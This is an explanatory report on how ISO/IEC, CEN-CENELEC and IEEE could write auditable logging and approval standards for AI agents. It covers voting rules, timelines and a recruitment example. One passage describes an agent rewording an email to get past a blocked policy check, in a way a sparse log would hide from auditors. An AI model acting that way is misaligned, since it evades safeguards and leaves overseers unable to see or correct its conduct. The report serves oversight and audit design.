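# Can consensus standards bodies specify auditability for autonomous AI agents?

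## Standards, audits and AI agents: the basic ideas

Consensus standards bodies write technical documents for companies, laboratories and public authorities to use in common. ISO, the best known, is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 writes international standards for artificial intelligence. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes standards that can gain legal weight under the EU's AI Act. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has its own standards process.

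An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions through software tools, with little human direction. Organisations already let agents act for them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme on standards for agents in February 2026, and NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes agents that work on their own for hours, write and debug code, manage email and shop for goods. If an agent harms someone, anyone examining its conduct will need evidence of what it did and a criterion, meaning a requirement to judge that conduct against. Standards bodies could supply criteria and require companies to keep the evidence. It is uncertain whether they can write requirements precise enough for an auditor to check, and soon enough to affect how companies build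 and use agents.

The evidence available for auditing agents is currently often thin. Researchers have used a program to check stored histories of agents' work against rules about the order of events. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), those histories rarely included human approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action. On a collection of failures in multi-agent systems, the best of three early methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases. Public information about agent products is also patchy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents and starts from the observation that even basic questions, such as who develops the most influential agents, had no clear answer.

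### How an AI agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on text that produces text in reply to an input. The model alone cannot send an email. For that it needs surrounding software, which *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls the harness and defines as "all code that executes between model calls".

The harness gives the model a goal, a list of tools and the history so far. The model returns a tool call, which is a request to outside software, such as an email server or a database. The harness carries out the call, puts the result into a form the model can read, adds it to the history and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or someone stops it. A long history may exceed the model's input limit, so the harness also shortens it, and may save notes to a memory for later steps.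 An agent can also delegate a task, and some authority, to another agent, which may belong to another company.

For a program that scores job applications one at a time, a short record of the application, the score, the time and the program version covers each use. An examiner with the same version can usually produce the same score again. An agent's record has to hold much more, because each step depends on what came before it, including what a tool returned that day and how much of the history the harness kept. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) counts tool calls, approval decisions, delegation requests and outside effects, such as a changed file, as agent actions, and it locates harm in the sequence of actions rather than in any single one.

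*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the sequence of events matters. A log shows that an agent queried customer records and then sent an email. It omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent then changed the text, and that a person approved the new version. From this log, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent reworded its message to get past the check.

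### The recruitment example

An employer uses an agent to help fill a job. The agent reads 400 applications, calls a background-check tool, has another vendor's agent rank the candidates and sends 380 rejections. One rejected applicant complains.

The AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. In the Act's terms, the employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The provider is the company that put the agent on the market under its own name. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), draft European standard prEN 18229-1 on logging, uses the Act's definitions of both terms.

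If the agent runs one background check for each applicant and delegates the ranking as a single task, it takes 1,181 actions, not counting retries and approvals: 400 readings, 400 checks, one delegation and 380 messages. Only a few of these actions concern the applicant who complained, and the ranking, which probably decided the outcome, took place inside another company's system.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that developers log every exchange between agents, including the calling agent's identity, a description of the task, the authorisation used, the time and the outcome. Such an entry would show when the employer's agent asked for a ranking, but not why the applicant came 212th rather than 12th. In the guide's sample format, the outcome is "completed", "failed" or "rejected".

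To find an explanation, the auditor needs the second vendor's records and a way to match them with the employer's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Where several agents work together, it makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that distributes work among them, responsible for keeping the records coherent across organisations. In the recruitment case, that operator is probably the employer or its supplier. Neither controls which records the ranking vendor keeps, unless a contract or standard requires specific ones.

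### Audit and auditability

The usual definition of an audit comes from ISO 19011, whose fourth edition, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), appeared in May 2026. An audit is a "systematic, independent and documented process" of obtaining objective evidence and objectively assessing how far the audited organisation meets the audit criteria. These criteria are the requirements with which the auditor compares the evidence, and they may come from a standard, a law or the organisation's own policies. Audit evidence consists of records, statements of fact or other information relevant to the criteria that the auditor can verify. Comparing the evidence with the criteria produces findings of conformity or nonconformity.

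Suppose the employer has a rule that a person must approve every rejection. That rule is the criterion, and the approval entries in the agent's log are the evidence. If the auditor finds 371 entries for 380 rejections, the auditor needs to find out whether nobody approved the other nine or the system failed to record the approvals. If the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't reach a finding on any of the 380. Nian and colleagues call a rule undecidable in this case, and they treat this as a separate result from compliance and violation.

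The employer's own staff would conduct a first-party audit, and an employer that examined its supplier, the ranking vendor, would conduct a second-party audit. Certification bodies and regulators conduct third-party audits. ISO expects auditors working independently of one another to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances, which gives a fair test for any future requirement on agents. If two competent auditors would read a requirement differently, it is too vague to audit against. ISO 19011 should be applied to agents with caution because it covers audits of management systems, meaning the policies, roles and processes by which an organisation pursues its aims. It can be used for other audits provided the planners consider what special competence the work demands, which for an AI agent would include the ability to read the harness's records.

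CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) defines auditability as the "capability of collecting and making available necessary evidential information" about how an AI system operates and how people use it, so that an audit can take place. The document is the European edition of the draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging. SC 42 adapted the definition from a cloud computing vocabulary by replacing "cloud service" with "AI system". The same draft defines a log as the stored record of events in a system, made up of separate entries. Traceability is a narrower idea, the ability to reconstruct from records how a system was functioning. In June 2026, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that another logging standard, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment and a vote, so neither was finished.

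To apply the word "necessary" in that definition, someone has to decide before the events take place which evidence an audit will need. The introduction to the CEN-CENELEC text acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. Nian and colleagues also require that the evidence be trustworthy for a system to be auditable, a condition the ISO/IEC definition leaves out. Otherwise, an employee who could edit the recruitment log unnoticed could add the nine missing approvals before the audit.

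### Reconstruction, testing and acceptability

Calls for "auditable AI" often treat three questions as one: whether an auditor can reconstruct what the agent did, whether anyone can test how it behaves, and whether its behaviour was acceptable. An agent can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

Reconstruction concerns a particular past run and depends entirely on the records. To answer the applicant's complaint, an auditor would want the application as the agent received it, the background-check result, the instructions sent to the ranking agent, the ranking it returned and any approval before the rejection. The detail of each entry matters as much as the number of entries. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can work out from it what happened.

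A test checks what the agent would do, including in situations that have never arisen. A tester might prepare pairs of applications that are identical except for the candidate's name, submit each pair many times, and count how often the two candidates fare differently. The repetition is needed because an agent may act differently on different runs. The log of the original run cannot replace this test because it holds only one outcome for each of 400 different people. However, the test cannot establish what happened to the person who complained. It also requires a working copy of the agent, a safe substitute for the background-check service, and the version of the ranking vendor's agent that was running at the time, none of which a log provides.

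Suppose the auditor has both a full log and a careful test, and the test shows that candidates with one sort of name lose out in 3% more of the pairs. The log and the test don't settle whether 3% is too much, or whether a ten-year-old debt in a background check is a proper ground for rejection. These are questions of acceptability, and the answers come from law, policy or a prior agreement. Nian and colleagues frame their questions slightly differently, asking what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Their question about compliance presupposes a policy, and they have in mind policies that a machine can check, such as a rule that a given tool requires the user's prior approval. A machine could also check a rule that a person must approve every rejection, but not a rule that rejections must be fair, however much the agent records.

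Calling an agent auditable therefore means only that the evidence exists and that an auditor can get it. An auditable agent could still discriminate, and the employer using it could have a perfect record of 380 discriminatory rejections.

### Standards and consensus

The IEC's Electropedia entry *standard* (2013) reproduces the official definition of a standard as a consensus-based document, approved by a recognised body, that provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results" for repeated use. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013) defines consensus as general agreement in which no important interested group keeps opposing the text on a substantial issue, after a process that tries to consider every party's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not imply unanimity. A committee can thus overrule a delegate who dislikes a detail,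 but an important group that keeps objecting to a substantial point can hold up the text.

What an auditor can learn from a standard depends on what the standard governs. A management system standard governs an organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its development or use of AI. *Information technology* (2026), a catalogue entry from the Estonian standards body EVS, says it took effect in Estonia in April 2026. EN 18286, the subject of EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), sets them for quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. A recruitment software company could satisfy either standard, and an auditor could confirm it, without anyone looking up what its agent did with a particular job application.

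A product standard sets requirements for the product itself. For example, ISO's standard for ISOFIX child seats covers how a seat attaches to a car, not how the manufacturer runs its factory. The nearest equivalent for agents would state what the system must be able to record, or what it must never do without approval.

A test-method standard prescribes how to measure something, so that two laboratories can compare their results. For the recruitment agent, it would fix the number of paired applications, the details that vary within a pair, the number of repetitions and the formula for the difference. It need not set a pass mark. Few such standards exist for AI agents so far. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC NP TS 12831* lists ISO/IEC TS 5471, guidelines for evaluating the quality of AI systems, as still in development.

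Data-format standards specify how to write information down, as ISO 8601 does for dates and times and ISO 4217 does for currencies. They matter when an auditor has to combine two companies' logs. Suppose the employer's system writes the day first and the ranking vendor's system writes the month first. If the employer requests a ranking on 3 April 2026 and the vendor produces it that day, the employer's log shows 03/04/2026 and the vendor's shows 04/03/2026. An auditor who reads both dates day-first would conclude that the ranking came a month before the request. Under ISO 8601, both systems would write 2026-04-03.

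A single document can mix these kinds. ISO (1976) defined a technical specification broadly enough to cover quality levels, terminology, test methods and labelling, or to serve as a code of practice. Most of the draft prEN 18229-1, for example, concerns what an AI system can log, but CEN-CENELEC also included a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, a task for people at the provider. An auditor would check the logging by examining the system, and the reassessment by asking the provider for its minutes and reasons.

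## How a proposal becomes a standard in ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and IEEE

A standard on approval records would close one gap in the recruitment example. Whenever an agent takes an action that affects a person, its log would have to show who approved the action, what the approver saw and when they agreed. Supporters could propose such a standard to SC 42, JTC 21 or IEEE, which differ in who votes, what majority is required and what effect the finished document has.

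### ISO/IEC: one vote for each country

The thresholds below come from the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026). On 5 October 2026, this single edition replaced the rulebook that ISO and IEC had shared and its separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1, as ISO (2026) had announced in May.

The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, such as ANSI for the United States, and each country has one vote. Participating members (P-members) must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings, while observing members (O-members) may comment and attend. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) counts 49 P-members, 26 O-members and more than 800 experts. Outside organisations can join as liaisons, and ISO lists IEEE, Consumers International and the European Commission among those at SC 42. Liaisons in their category can comment and propose new work but cannot vote.

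The approval-records project would begin as a new work item proposal. A national body or a liaison fills in a form justifying the work, names a project leader and supplies a draft or at least an outline. The P-members then have 12 weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens the period. Approval requires a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting, and in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of those in favour must nominate experts to do the work. A vote against counts only if the country gives a reason. If the subject is too immature for a proposal, the committee can first study it as a preliminary item for up to 24 months.

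Experts in a working group next write the working draft. National bodies appoint most of them, but they serve in a personal capacity, not as delegates. Once the experts reach consensus, their text goes to the whole committee as a committee draft. Members get at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee has to respond to every comment. The chair normally judges without a vote whether the P-members agree but, if in doubt, can rely on a two-thirds vote. The chair can also skip the committee draft when the working group's experts already agree.

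The next stage is the draft international standard (DIS). All national bodies in ISO and IEC, even those that don't belong to SC 42, have 12 weeks to vote on it. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments aren't counted.

The second test is often the harder one. If 40 P-members and 10 other national bodies vote, 27 P-members in favour meet the first test. But the 13 P-members against are 26% of the 50 votes, so the draft fails even if all ten other bodies support it. With their support, it needs 28 P-members in favour to pass.

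A DIS that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it and usually issues a final draft international standard (FDIS), on which national bodies vote for six weeks under the same two tests. Nobody can change the technical content of an FDIS, and ISO and IEC keep any comments for the next revision. Once ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard, became an FDIS, national bodies could therefore only accept or reject it.

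ISO and IEC publish an approved standard within six weeks. National bodies may adopt it as a national standard, but ISO and IEC do not require them to.

### CEN-CENELEC: a request, a weighted vote and a duty to adopt

If the approval-records standard were to support the AI Act, it would start with a standardisation request, a legal act in which the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to draft standards by a deadline. While the request is still a draft, a temporary group of national members, partner organisations and other interested parties comments on it. The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, on which every national member has a delegate, then accept or refuse the formal request. Refusals are rare. In 2025 CEN accepted 13 requests, including an amended one on AI, and rejected none.

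Some members of CEN and CENELEC, including the UK's national body, are from outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and have no say in the decisive count on requested work. Since 9 July 2023, EU law has reserved key decisions on this work for the national bodies of EEA countries (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). According to CEN's *Voting policy*, these decisions include accepting a request, starting the projects it needs, and adopting, revising or withdrawing the resulting standards. When members vote on a request, CEN counts the votes twice, once for EEA members only and once for all members.

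JTC 21 would give the drafting to a working group of experts, who again serve in a personal capacity. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) still advises them to be aware of national positions, so that members are less likely to reject the draft later. The committee also has to take account of ISO and IEC work in its field, so if SC 42 had a text on approval records, JTC 21 would naturally start there.

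The draft then goes to enquiry, as prEN 18229-1 did. National bodies collect comments in their own countries and vote for or against the draft, or abstain. Four European organisations that represent consumers, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses cannot vote but can submit formal opinions. The drafting committee has committed to consider and answer them. CEN received 57 such opinions in 2025, of which 15 were unfavourable.

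Once the working group has dealt with the comments, it finalises the text and the committee sends it to the formal vote, following the procedure in CENELEC's *Formal Vote*. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* rules out technical changes between this vote and publication. A delegation that wants a different requirement must therefore get it into the text before the vote or vote against the whole document. Larger countries' votes carry more weight, whereas in ISO/IEC Luxembourg's vote equals Germany's. A few large countries can therefore block a European draft more easily than the same number of small ones.

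Once CEN-CENELEC approves a European Standard, every national member has to publish it as an identical national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. ISO and IEC do not impose this duty. If one country's standard let a manager approve rejections in batches of fifty, and the new European Standard required a separate approval for each, the national body would have to withdraw its old standard. Companies can still ignore the European Standard unless a law or contract requires them to follow it. Whether following it counts as obeying the AI Act depends on a separate decision by the Commission to cite it in the Official Journal. The first AI Act standard to complete the CEN-CENELEC process was EN 18286, on quality management, which was approved in June 2026.

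### IEEE: votes for people or for organisations

IEEE works without national delegations. One of its standards committees submits a project authorisation request setting out the standard's scope and purpose, and the IEEE Standards Board decides whether the work can start. A working group of interested people or organisations writes the draft. The standards committee then forms a separate balloting group, in which no single interest, such as software vendors, may dominate.

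IEEE has long required at least 75% of the balloting group to return a ballot and at least 75% of those who vote yes or no to approve the draft. Abstentions count as returned ballots, but they must stay below 30% of the ballots returned. In a group of 80, at least 60 must return a ballot. If only 60 do and 12 of them abstain, 36 of the remaining 48 must vote yes, so 45% of the group can approve a standard.

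A member who votes no should explain what change would win their support. The committee answers the comments, then sends its changes and any unresolved objections back to the balloting group. Members can then change their votes in response to someone else's objection. A draft can go forward with unresolved objections, but the Standards Board checks whether the committee followed the procedure before giving final approval.

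The authorisation request also sets whether individuals or entities vote. In an individual project, each person has one vote and should use their own judgement, although a large AI company may employ several of the voters. In an entity project, each company, university or agency has one vote, however many staff it sends. In a project on approval records, entity voting would stop a large vendor from getting several votes, but a freelance auditor could take part only through an organisation.

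### Sustained objections and the word "appropriate"

In ISO/IEC, the chair and the committee's other leaders have more power than a group that persistently objects to a text, although the definition of consensus seems to let an important group block it. The leaders decide whether the opposition comes from an important part of the interests concerned, and they determine case by case which interests those are. If it doesn't, they record the objection and carry on. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed. ISO/IEC states that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The objector can appeal. Once a draft goes to a DIS or FDIS ballot, sustained opposition is no longer considered, and only the votes matter.

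In CEN-CENELEC, a committee chair has to seek unanimity first and consensus second. If both fail, the members can decide by majority, and the committee records the opposition.

Chairs still have good reason to avoid using these powers. An overruled delegation can later vote against the draft and persuade others to do the same. At the DIS stage, negative votes from just over a quarter of those voting are enough to stop the draft, so it is often easier to find wording that everyone can accept.

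The approval-records standard would need a rule on the accuracy of timestamps. One delegation wants times accurate to 10 milliseconds, because an agent can make several tool calls in a second. Another represents small vendors that run their agents on other companies' servers and can promise accuracy only to within one second. Both accept the sentence "The system shall record the time of each approval with appropriate accuracy", because each can interpret "appropriate" as its own figure. If the editor replaces "appropriate accuracy" with "an accuracy of 100 milliseconds", the first delegation will find the figure too loose and the second will find it too strict, and each can submit a negative vote with a technical comment objecting to it.

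The word "appropriate" passes the disagreement to the auditors, who can all read the sentence correctly and still reach different findings. Suppose the log gives 14:03:07 as the time of both a rejection and its approval. One auditor considers whole seconds appropriate for recruitment and finds conformity, while another finds nonconformity because the log cannot show whether the approval came first.

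Committees may have better reasons for general wording than a wish to end an argument. ISO/IEC tell them to prefer performance requirements to design requirements so that a standard suits different technologies, and an agent that trades shares may need finer timing than one that screens job applications. A performance requirement can still be specific. For example, an auditor could check the requirement "The log shall show whether each approval came before the action", even though it contains no number. Committees can also offer a few options where markets differ. When several laboratories test a method during drafting, ISO and IEC do not count that time against the project's deadline, so a committee could find out what accuracy small vendors can achieve before it argues about the figure.

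### One draft for two sets of voters

If SC 42 and JTC 21 each wrote their own standard on approval records, a vendor selling worldwide might have to build two kinds of log. The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN exists to avoid such duplication. One side leads the drafting, then both ballot their members on the same text at the same time, each under its own voting rules. If the text passes both ballots, it becomes both an international and a European standard. IEC and CENELEC have a similar arrangement. Shared texts are common. CEN-CENELEC published 1,433 European Standards in 2025 and counted 843 as identical to ISO or IEC standards.

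SC 42 and JTC 21 have cooperated on AI since at least 2021, when SC 42 assigned a representative to JTC 21. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 set up a group in 2022 to consider which JTC 21 projects the two could develop together. SC 42's business plan also includes balloting the TS 22440 series on functional safety in AI systems jointly with JTC 21 and an IEC subcommittee.

A shared draft has to satisfy two groups of voters. European members may want the approval record to contain whatever the AI Act requires, while members from countries without such a law may see those details as a needless burden. The more the two groups differ, the more tempting it is to use a vague word like "appropriate" instead of specifying what the record must contain.

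### Faster documents

All three of the quicker document types at ISO/IEC can contain requirements, so an auditor could use any of them as criteria. They are quicker because fewer people have to agree to them.

A technical specification suits a subject that is still developing, or a draft that failed to win enough support as a full standard. It needs an eight-week ballot and approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting. It skips the wider vote by all national bodies, in which a quarter of the votes can block a text. ISO/IEC also allow competing technical specifications, provided they do not conflict with an existing international standard. Two could therefore prescribe different formats for the same approval record, and an auditor would have to ask which one the company had followed.

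A publicly available specification, which answers an urgent market need, requires only a simple majority of the P-members voting. A draft supported by 21 of 40 voting P-members would pass, although it would fall well short of approval as a DIS. After six years at most, the committee must convert the document into another type or let it lapse.

An international workshop agreement needs no national vote. Any organisation can register for the workshop, the chair decides when the participants have reached consensus, and ISO or IEC publishes the result without further approval unless someone appeals. It too has a maximum life of six years. If most of the participants were agent vendors, the agreement would reflect what vendors could accept, and rejected job applicants might have had no one to represent them.

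CEN and CENELEC have their own technical specifications and workshop agreements. They can publish a technical specification when they doubt that consensus exists or cannot get enough support for a European Standard. National bodies have to announce the specification but need not withdraw conflicting standards. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and/or CENELEC Workshop Agreements* (2024) defines a workshop agreement as one that reflects an agreement between named individuals and organisations, who are responsible for its contents. It can take the form of computer code, which might suit a log format. In 2025, CEN and CENELEC published 73 technical specifications and 39 workshop agreements, compared with 1,433 full standards.

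The adoption process that ISO and IEC introduced in October 2026 saves drafting time without giving up the wide vote. A P-member or a liaison such as IEEE can propose an already published document, which goes directly to the DIS vote if two-thirds of the P-members voting agree. A consortium can also apply for the right to submit its own documents. The committee loses most of its influence over the wording, because a text that needs immediate technical changes must either leave the process or go through the ordinary stages. If IEEE finished a standard on approval records first, this would be the quickest way to turn it into an ISO/IEC standard.

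| | ISO/IEC (SC 42) | CEN-CENELEC (JTC 21) | IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work | Usually a national body or liaison | The Commission, for AI Act standards | An IEEE standards committee |
| Who votes on the final text | National bodies, one vote each | National bodies, with weighted votes; EEA members decide on requested work | Individuals or organisations, one vote each |
| Majority needed | Two-thirds of P-member votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative | Weighted majority | By long-standing rule, 75% of ballots returned and 75% of yes/no votes in favour |
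| Unresolved objection | Leaders record it and can proceed; objector can appeal | Committee can decide by majority and records the opposition | Balloting group sees it and can change its votes |
| Duty of national bodies | None; they may adopt the standard | Adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards | None |

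## How long standards take, and what it costs to hurry them

Agreeing on the text of a standard takes far longer than voting on it. At ISO/IEC, a standard on approval records would spend less than six months in its two wide ballots. By October 2025, the AI Act standards were so late that CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure, against the wishes of some of the people writing the standards.

### Five standards and their dates

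The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, the international logging standard, took 20 months to get ready for a vote, and the voting took less than three. A catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, dates the project's registration to 15 March 2024, and the cover of the ISO/IEC draft gives the voting period as 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. The text had reached its final draft by early June 2026.

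The European logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is further behind. According to its catalogue entry, the draft should have gone to enquiry by 12 February 2025. It reached enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late.

Sources differ by several months on when EN 18286, the quality management standard, came out because they refer to different events. The enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, and the vote on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026, according to the CEN-CENELEC catalogue. On 30 July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the standard was out. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the month of publication as October, which is when the Commission cited the standard. The Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy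 Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

Two older standards suggest how long the process normally takes. IEEE authorised work on IEEE 7001, its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, in December 2016 and approved it in December 2021. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI in an organisation, in December 2023, but it took effect in Estonia only in April 2026.

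| Standard | Dated steps | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management for AI providers | Commission's request May 2023; enquiry from 30 October 2025; vote closed 11 June 2026; out by 30 July 2026; cited 14 October 2026 | 41 months from request to citation |
| ISO/IEC 24970, AI system logging | Registered 15 March 2024; DIS vote 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026; final draft by early June 2026 | Nearly 27 months from registration to final draft |
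| prEN 18229-1, logging under the AI Act | Commission's request May 2023; enquiry due 12 February 2025, begun 28 May 2026; publication listed for 30 May 2027 | 48 months from request to publication, if it keeps to the listed date |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | Published December 2023; in effect in Estonia April 2026 | 28 months from publication to Estonian adoption |
| IEEE 7001, transparency of autonomous systems | Authorised December 2016; approved December 2021 | 5 years from authorisation to approval |

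### Why the AI Act standards are late

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the AI Act standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025, the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

One cause was that the request came before the law was final. For almost 14 months, JTC 21 worked towards requirements that lawmakers could still change. When the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, JTC 21 had about nine months left until the first deadline.

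JTC 21 also had to write its own standard on quality management because the European Commission judged the most obvious existing text, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable. The Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that "risk" means something different in ISO/IEC 42001 than in the Act, and that their management systems have different overall objectives.

In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts against a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under the checklist, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and others should be able to reproduce the tests. The officials found problems with the drafts' structure and scope, the level of detail in the technical requirements, and the way the standards fitted together.

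This checklist makes consensus harder to reach. A vague phrase such as "appropriate accuracy" may get a draft through its vote, but the Commission could still refuse to cite the standard, and the committee would then have to return to the disagreement it had avoided. Some of the delay may therefore be necessary to write requirements that an auditor can use.

Inexperience may have added to the delay. Slides on JTC 21 in a Council of the EU document include requests for national bodies to submit high-quality comments that reflect a national consensus, and to support newly appointed experts. A committee has to deal with every comment it receives, even those backed by only one person in a country.

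### The new dates for high-risk systems

The EU responded by allowing more time for compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026. Its preamble cites the late standards, along with delays in setting up national authorities and the bodies that assess conformity. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August.

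The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of a regulated product.

Even the new date leaves little time for logging. If CEN-CENELEC publishes prEN 18229-1 on the listed date, 30 May 2027, and the Commission cites it 76 days later, the citation will appear in mid-August 2027. The Commission took that long to cite EN 18286 after CEN-CENELEC's announcement. The company that supplies the employer's recruitment agent would then have about three and a half months to compare its logs with the final text, change its software and show that it conforms. It could start earlier from the draft, but the final version might no longer allow what it had built. Another 15-month delay like the last one would push the citation to almost a year after the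 requirements apply.

Some agents will be exempt from the requirements for longer. If a provider lawfully puts the first copy of a high-risk system on the market before the requirements apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment agent first sold in November 2027 could therefore still lack the required logs in 2029. But if replacing an agent's language model counts as a significant change, few agents are likely to keep the exemption for long, because vendors replace models often.

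### How far agents can change while a text stands still

A standard can also be out of date on the day it takes effect, because agents keep improving after the committee finishes the technical content. If some measure of their capability doubles every *d* months, and the standard takes effect *T* months after its content is final, the measure will have grown by a factor of 2^(T/d) in that time.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and used those times to work out how long a task each AI model could complete with a 50% success rate. By their widely used estimate, that length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the growth may have sped up in 2024.

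The text of ISO/IEC 24970 froze when it became a final draft, around the start of June 2026, 18 months before the high-risk requirements begin to apply on 2 December 2027. If the length of task that agents can handle doubles every seven months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(18/7), or about 5.9, in that time. Agents that could handle an eight-hour task when the text froze would then be able to handle one of about 47 hours, more than a working week. If the doubling time is four months, the factor is about 23 and the task is 181 hours long, more than a working month. An employer still relying on the same edition in December 2029 would be 42 months past the freeze, and at seven months per doubling the factor would be 64.

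These figures are rough. The measure comes mainly from software tasks, and progress in screening job applications may be faster or slower. A model that succeeds half the time is much less reliable than most employers would accept. The formula assumes a constant growth rate, which gets less certain with every year added to *T*. An agent that can work six times as long isn't necessarily six times as hard to audit.

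Tests on paid work show the same trend. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The best score thus rose more than sixteenfold in about the time EN 18286, which already had a finished draft, took to go through its last stages, from enquiry in October 2025 to citation in the Official Journal less than four weeks before Anthropic's report.

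That is about four doublings in 13 months, but the formula shouldn't use this rate. The score cannot exceed 100%, so it can double only once more. It also gives no information about the projects that agents still fail, which may be the hardest.

### Which requirements age

Growing capability affects some requirements much more than others. A rule that the log must show whether each approval came before the action applies equally well to an agent that takes ten steps and one that takes ten thousand, because the order of an approval and, for example, a rejection email doesn't depend on the number of steps. A standard date format also remains suitable as agents become more capable, and so does a requirement to record which version of the agent was running and who approved its actions.

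Some requirements become ineffective while remaining easy to check. Suppose a standard requires a person to review every rejection, and each review takes two minutes. One person can review the 380 rejections in the recruitment example in less than 13 hours. If the employer later gives the agent six times as many applications, the reviews take 76 hours, and the reviewer will be tempted to click "approve" without reading. The log would still contain an approval for every rejection, so an auditor would still find that the employer met the standard. The committee would need to add another requirement to preserve the rule's purpose, such as a record of what the reviewer opened and for how long.

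A list of events to log can also become outdated. A committee that thinks of an agent as one program calling a few tools might require the agent to log only certain tool calls. If the agent later began to delegate tasks to other agents, the list would not cover delegation. A general phrase such as "all events relevant to risk" would cover it, but two auditors might disagree about what else the phrase includes. A committee can reduce the problem by fixing the fields of a log entry in the standard and listing the event types in an annex that it revises more often, though even an annex needs some form of approval.

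Tests of behaviour usually age fastest. Once every agent passes a fixed set of tasks, laboratories can still reproduce the test exactly, but it no longer separates good agents from bad ones. A list of known attacks also goes out of date when attackers invent new ones. A standard could instead require testers to choose tasks that the agent's current users give it. This requirement would stay relevant for longer, but two laboratories might choose different tasks and get different results.

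Delay therefore harms testing standards more than record-keeping standards. If SC 42 takes 27 months to agree on a log format, most of the format will probably still be useful, but agents might master a set of test tasks before the final vote if those took as long.

### The shortcut of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC tried to recover some of the lost time at a meeting of their Technical Boards on 14–16 October 2025. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, although the high-risk requirements were then still due to apply in August 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes.

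The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups, which would normally have finished the texts, would receive them "for information and final comments". Each draft would then go to public enquiry as usual. If the result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start immediately after publication.

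Several key people involved objected, according to *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (23 October 2025), from the regulatory news service MLex. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* reports that the objectors included the leaders of several of the AI standards, who asked CEN and CENELEC to bring back the consensus-building process.

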